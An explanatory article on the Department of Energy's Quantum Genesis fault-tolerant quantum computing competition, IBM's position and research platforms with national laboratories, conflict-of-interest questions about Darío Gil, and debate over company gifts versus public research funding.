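Quantum Genesis is the Department of Energy's (DOE's) plan to have a fault-tolerant quantum computer working on scientific problems by 2028. DOE launched it on 23 June 2026, a month before IBM's pledge. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026), it consists of a competition for companies, a national facility where scientists can use the machines, and research on applications.

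DOE opened the competition on 17 September with planned funding of up to $215 million. The White House included it in the announcements at its October science summit, as IANS reported, so some people date it to that month. Entrants must build a machine with at least 100 logical qubits that can perform hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations. MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems* gives the terms.

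| Part of the competition | Planned money | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Up to $1.5 million per company | Meet early milestones |
| Phase II, main pool | $100 million, shared | Demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits |
| Phase II, first bonus | $50 million, shared | Demonstrate at least 150 logical qubits |
| Phase II, second bonus | $50 million, shared | Demonstrate at least 200 logical qubits |

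The three pools total $200 million, which leaves $15 million for Phase I, enough for ten awards of the maximum size. If three companies reached 100 logical qubits, only one of them reached 200, and DOE divided each pool equally, that company would receive about $133 million from Phase II.

Congress has not yet approved most of this money; DOE had $2.5 million for the competition in fiscal 2026. A company could therefore spend years building a machine for a prize that Congress later declines to fund.

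DOE has relaxed its target for the number of qubits. In June, Quantum Computing Report (2026) gave the target as 150 to 250 logical qubits, with 100,000 "hard" operations and one error per 100 million operations. The "hundreds of millions" of operations in the September terms are compatible with the June figure of 100,000, because hard operations such as T gates can be a small share of the total. But at one error per 100 million operations, a run of 300 million would be error-free only about 5% of the time. Companies will need either a lower error rate or many repeated runs.

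On 8 October DOE published eight types of problem that it will use to judge whether a quantum computer is useful for science. They include chemical reactions, materials under the extreme conditions of a fusion plant, the structure of atomic nuclei, and large sets of linear equations. The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems* reports that companies must compare their results with the best known classical methods. Several claims of quantum advantage have failed that test.

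The national facility may matter more to IBM than the prizes. The full $200 million in prizes equals only 2% of what IBM plans to spend, whereas a supplier to the facility could have DOE as a customer for many years. The facility is to offer several types of quantum computer, but DOE did not give a budget or name any suppliers in its announcement.

### Has IBM entered the competition?

IBM does not appear to have said publicly whether it entered before applications closed on 19 October, and there seems to be no public list of entrants. IBM had good reasons to apply, since Phase I pays for early milestones and entrants work closely with experts from the laboratories.

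The timetable is a problem for IBM, though. In October, IBM (2026) again gave 2029 as the date for Starling, a year after DOE's target. An intermediate machine might have enough logical qubits by 2028, but DOE is asking for hundreds of millions of operations, more than the 100 million gates planned for Starling. Unless IBM and DOE count operations differently, IBM would have to meet a harder target than Starling's a year earlier.

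### The platforms with Oak Ridge and Fermilab

IBM is helping DOE prepare for fault-tolerant machines, whether or not the company has entered. In November it announced two research platforms with national laboratories, each designed to solve a different engineering problem.

The platform with Oak Ridge and AMD is for error correction, in which a classical computer has to interpret the checks on the qubits before more errors pile up. Researchers will use AMD's processors to compare ways of doing this and see which still work on larger systems. Scott Crowder, an IBM vice-president, says in FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD* that the platform will help speed up the building of the machines DOE wants. IBM and AMD will also use the results to design their future products.

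With Fermilab and NVIDIA, IBM plans to study how to make several quantum processors work as one computer. IBM needs this for Starling. Fermilab's physicists would use the same equipment to study neutrinos, atomic nuclei and the forces between quarks. Anna Grassellino, Fermilab's chief technology officer, says in IBM's announcement that the work is an important step towards a future DOE quantum facility.

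Neither platform guarantees IBM a place in that facility. But by the time DOE chooses the facility's equipment, staff at two DOE laboratories will have spent years working with IBM's hardware. They could still advise against choosing IBM, since they will also know the hardware's weaknesses well.

### Could free time tie the laboratories to IBM?

Free computer time could make the laboratories dependent on IBM if scientists built up code, skills and habits that were hard to transfer to another company's machines. By IBM's count, nearly 70% of quantum developers already use Qiskit, its package for writing and running quantum circuits. If the laboratories relied on IBM and the free period ended in 2031, IBM could charge them more than it could charge a new customer.

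The code is fairly easy to move. Qiskit is open-source, and a circuit written in it is a list of gates on numbered qubits. Software can translate that list for another company's machine. Some circuits would get shorter, because in many trapped-ion computers any two qubits can interact directly, so the circuits wouldn't need the swaps they need on Heron. The software that links quantum processors to the scheduler Slurm is also open-source and works with machines from more than one manufacturer.

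Other parts of a project are harder to transfer. Error mitigation depends on the errors of a particular machine, so a team that changed machines would have to measure them again. Speed can matter just as much. Heron took about four and a half minutes to collect a million shots for one fragment of the molten salt. A machine that took 100 shots a second would need almost three hours, so a method that needs huge numbers of shots might be impractical on it even if the code ran perfectly.

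Still, researchers can move work between very different machines when they have a reason to. Qedma's team ran part of the driven magnet experiment on Quantinuum's computers as well as IBM's. A laboratory that regularly did the same would check its results and avoid depending on one supplier.

DOE also has several suppliers. Oak Ridge's user programme already offers machines from other companies, and DOE's competition is open to superconducting circuits, neutral atoms, trapped ions, electron spins and light. A DOE advisory group interviewed people from IBM, Google, Amazon, IonQ, Quantinuum, QuEra, Rigetti and D-Wave for its report on the future of quantum computing, the *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report* (2026). IBM is not the only quantum company with Genesis projects. Intelligence Community News' *BlueQubit and partners secure Genesis Mission grants* reports awards totalling $1.5 million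 to BlueQubit and its partners, with Microsoft among the collaborators.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is also evaluating several technologies. IBM is one of six companies in the final stage of that evaluation, along with Atom Computing, Diraq, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. IonQ says its agreement for this stage could be worth up to $300 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. With that kind of support available, IBM's gift of free computer time to DOE is unlikely to drive its rivals out of business.

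The more realistic worry is that scientists may choose IBM's machines because they are free, even when their problems would run slightly better on a trapped-ion machine. Over five years, many such choices could give the laboratories far more experience with IBM's machines than with anyone else's, which would influence what they bought next.

As a possible safeguard, DOE has set aside up to $45 million for its laboratories to develop quantum computer tests that do not favour any one type of hardware. Tanner Crowder, who leads quantum information science at DOE's Office of Science, describes the aim as "hardware-neutral benchmarking" in FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*. If another company's machine tested better for a problem, a laboratory would have a solid reason to pay for it even with free IBM time available.

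The risk of dependence seems modest. It would be greater if DOE cut its spending on other companies' machines because time on IBM's was free, but there is no sign so far that it plans to.

### Darío Gil's former job

Darío Gil, the head of the Genesis Mission and DOE's Under Secretary for Science, used to run IBM Research, the part of IBM that made the pledge. He told a House committee that he was its 12th director (Gil, 2025, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*). When Trump chose Gil in January 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company was "honored and supportive", according to Nextgov's *Trump taps IBM’s Darío Gil for Energy’s undersecretary for science and innovation* (2025).

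Gil had support well beyond IBM. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which has more than 100 member organisations, urged the Senate to act quickly on his nomination, according to AAU's *Energy Sciences Coalition Encourages Senate Action on Dr. Dario Gil Nomination*. The Senate confirmed him in September 2025 in a single 51–47 vote on nearly 50 nominees. Zhang reported that Gil was still IBM's director of research at the time.

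Gil brought some of IBM's ideas into government. At the confirmation hearing in April 2025, Gil said it was time to build a "quantum-centric supercomputer" (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Science Nominee Bullish on AI, Quantum, and Fusion*). That is IBM's term for combining quantum and classical machines. As a result, DOE's plans fit unusually well with IBM's, though an expert naturally keeps views formed over a career, and many scientists outside IBM also want to combine the two kinds of machine.

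The public record shows that Gil took some steps to avoid conflicts of interest. The Office of Government Ethics lists three certificates of divestiture for him from 2025. These certificates let officials postpone the tax on gains from assets they have to sell because of a possible conflict. The list does not name the assets, so it does not show whether they included IBM shares.

That list does not make clear what Gil agreed to do about decisions involving IBM. People nominated to such posts normally sign an ethics agreement. Under a typical rule in an earlier energy secretary's agreement, published by the Office of Government Ethics, the secretary could not take a substantial part in any specific matter to which a former company was a party for one year after leaving it, unless an ethics official allowed it.

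If Gil agreed to the same rule and left IBM on taking office, the year would have run until about September 2026. It would have covered the choice of IBM's project and any agreement about the $50 million, both in July, but not the November platforms or the judging of the competition. The rule would not have stopped Gil from designing the competition, because a programme open to every company is general policy, not a specific matter involving IBM.

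DOE's review process gives some protection against an unfair project award, because independent experts normally judge applications on scientific merit before an official makes the final choice. IBM's project also competed with thousands of others, and the award is trivial for a company of IBM's size.

Merit review does not cover the pledge, because IBM did not have to compete to offer free computer time. The pledge raises the question of whether DOE will favour IBM later, when it awards prizes or buys machines for the national facility. Those decisions could involve hundreds of times as much money as the project award.

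There is no public evidence that Gil influenced the choice of IBM's project, arranged the pledge or otherwise favoured IBM. Some of DOE's decisions have been inconvenient for IBM. The competition's 2028 target comes a year before Starling is due, and the lower minimum of 100 logical qubits helps IBM's rivals as much as IBM. Before taking office, Gil also told senators that DOE should keep leading across different types of quantum computer, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Questions for the Record Submitted to Dr. Dario Gil* (2025).

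DOE's other officials could be more careful about appearances too. In June 2026 its chief of staff, Carl Coe, spoke at an IBM event for government customers about the response to the first Genesis call, MeriTalk reported. At the time, IBM was waiting to hear whether DOE had selected IBM's project. Officials often speak at companies' conferences, and Coe does not seem to have revealed anything about particular applicants. DOE could settle most doubts by publishing who approved the IBM award and whether Gil recused himself from the decision.

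### Do company gifts hide cuts to public research?

Critics argue that the administration is celebrating gifts from technology companies while cutting public funding for science. Mother Jones made this argument after the October summit, where Trump announced $2.4 billion in company pledges and gave medals to several technology leaders. The magazine pointed to lost funding for research on chronic diseases and climate change, and noted that the leaders or their companies had given money to causes Trump supports. IBM was not among the companies it discussed.

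There is evidence that research budgets are under pressure. The president has asked to cut the National Science Foundation's by more than half. In written questions to Gil in April 2025, Senator Ron Wyden said that a spending freeze had suspended $37 million of research at Argonne and caused Lawrence Livermore to lose a $7 million project on the electricity grid. At a House hearing that December, one member warned that proposed DOE cuts and frozen awards could undermine the Genesis Mission, according to Nimitz Tech (2025).

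Gil replied to Wyden that he was not aware of any specific plans to freeze or suspend funding, and that the country should strengthen its laboratories. The administration has since pointed to new spending, saying that federal agencies have committed $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and that the National Science Foundation will put $1.5 billion into independent research laboratories. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that DOE also announced $96 million for early-career researchers in October. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called it the most transformative day for American science since the reorganisation that followed the Second World War.

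These figures address only part of the criticism. An agency can commit billions to AI and still spend less on research overall if it takes the money from other fields. Requested cuts may also not take effect, because Congress sets the final budget. The fairest test would compare what each agency spent on research before and after, leaving out company gifts.

The summit's headline total makes that comparison harder. The administration announced more than $6 billion in science initiatives, but at least $2.7 billion came from companies and philanthropists. Another $2.8 billion was for joint projects with universities, a state government or private partners, and the public share of that is unclear. The total also seems to include the $215 million quantum competition, which DOE had opened three weeks earlier. Congress has yet to provide most of its funding.

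The gifts are far too small to replace public funding. In 2025, Gil put federal spending on research and development at slightly less than $200 billion a year. The companies' $2.4 billion would be little more than 1% of that, even if delivered in a single year. A 5% cut in that federal spending would remove about four times as much. IBM's pledge averages at most $10 million a year, about a quarter of the value of the research that Wyden said the freeze had suspended at Argonne alone.

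Laboratories can't pay salaries with machine time, either. A laboratory that lost the chemists and programmers who prepare circuits would have less use for a quantum computer, however cheap it was. Because IBM promised only "up to" $50 million, deep cuts to the laboratories could also reduce how much IBM gives.
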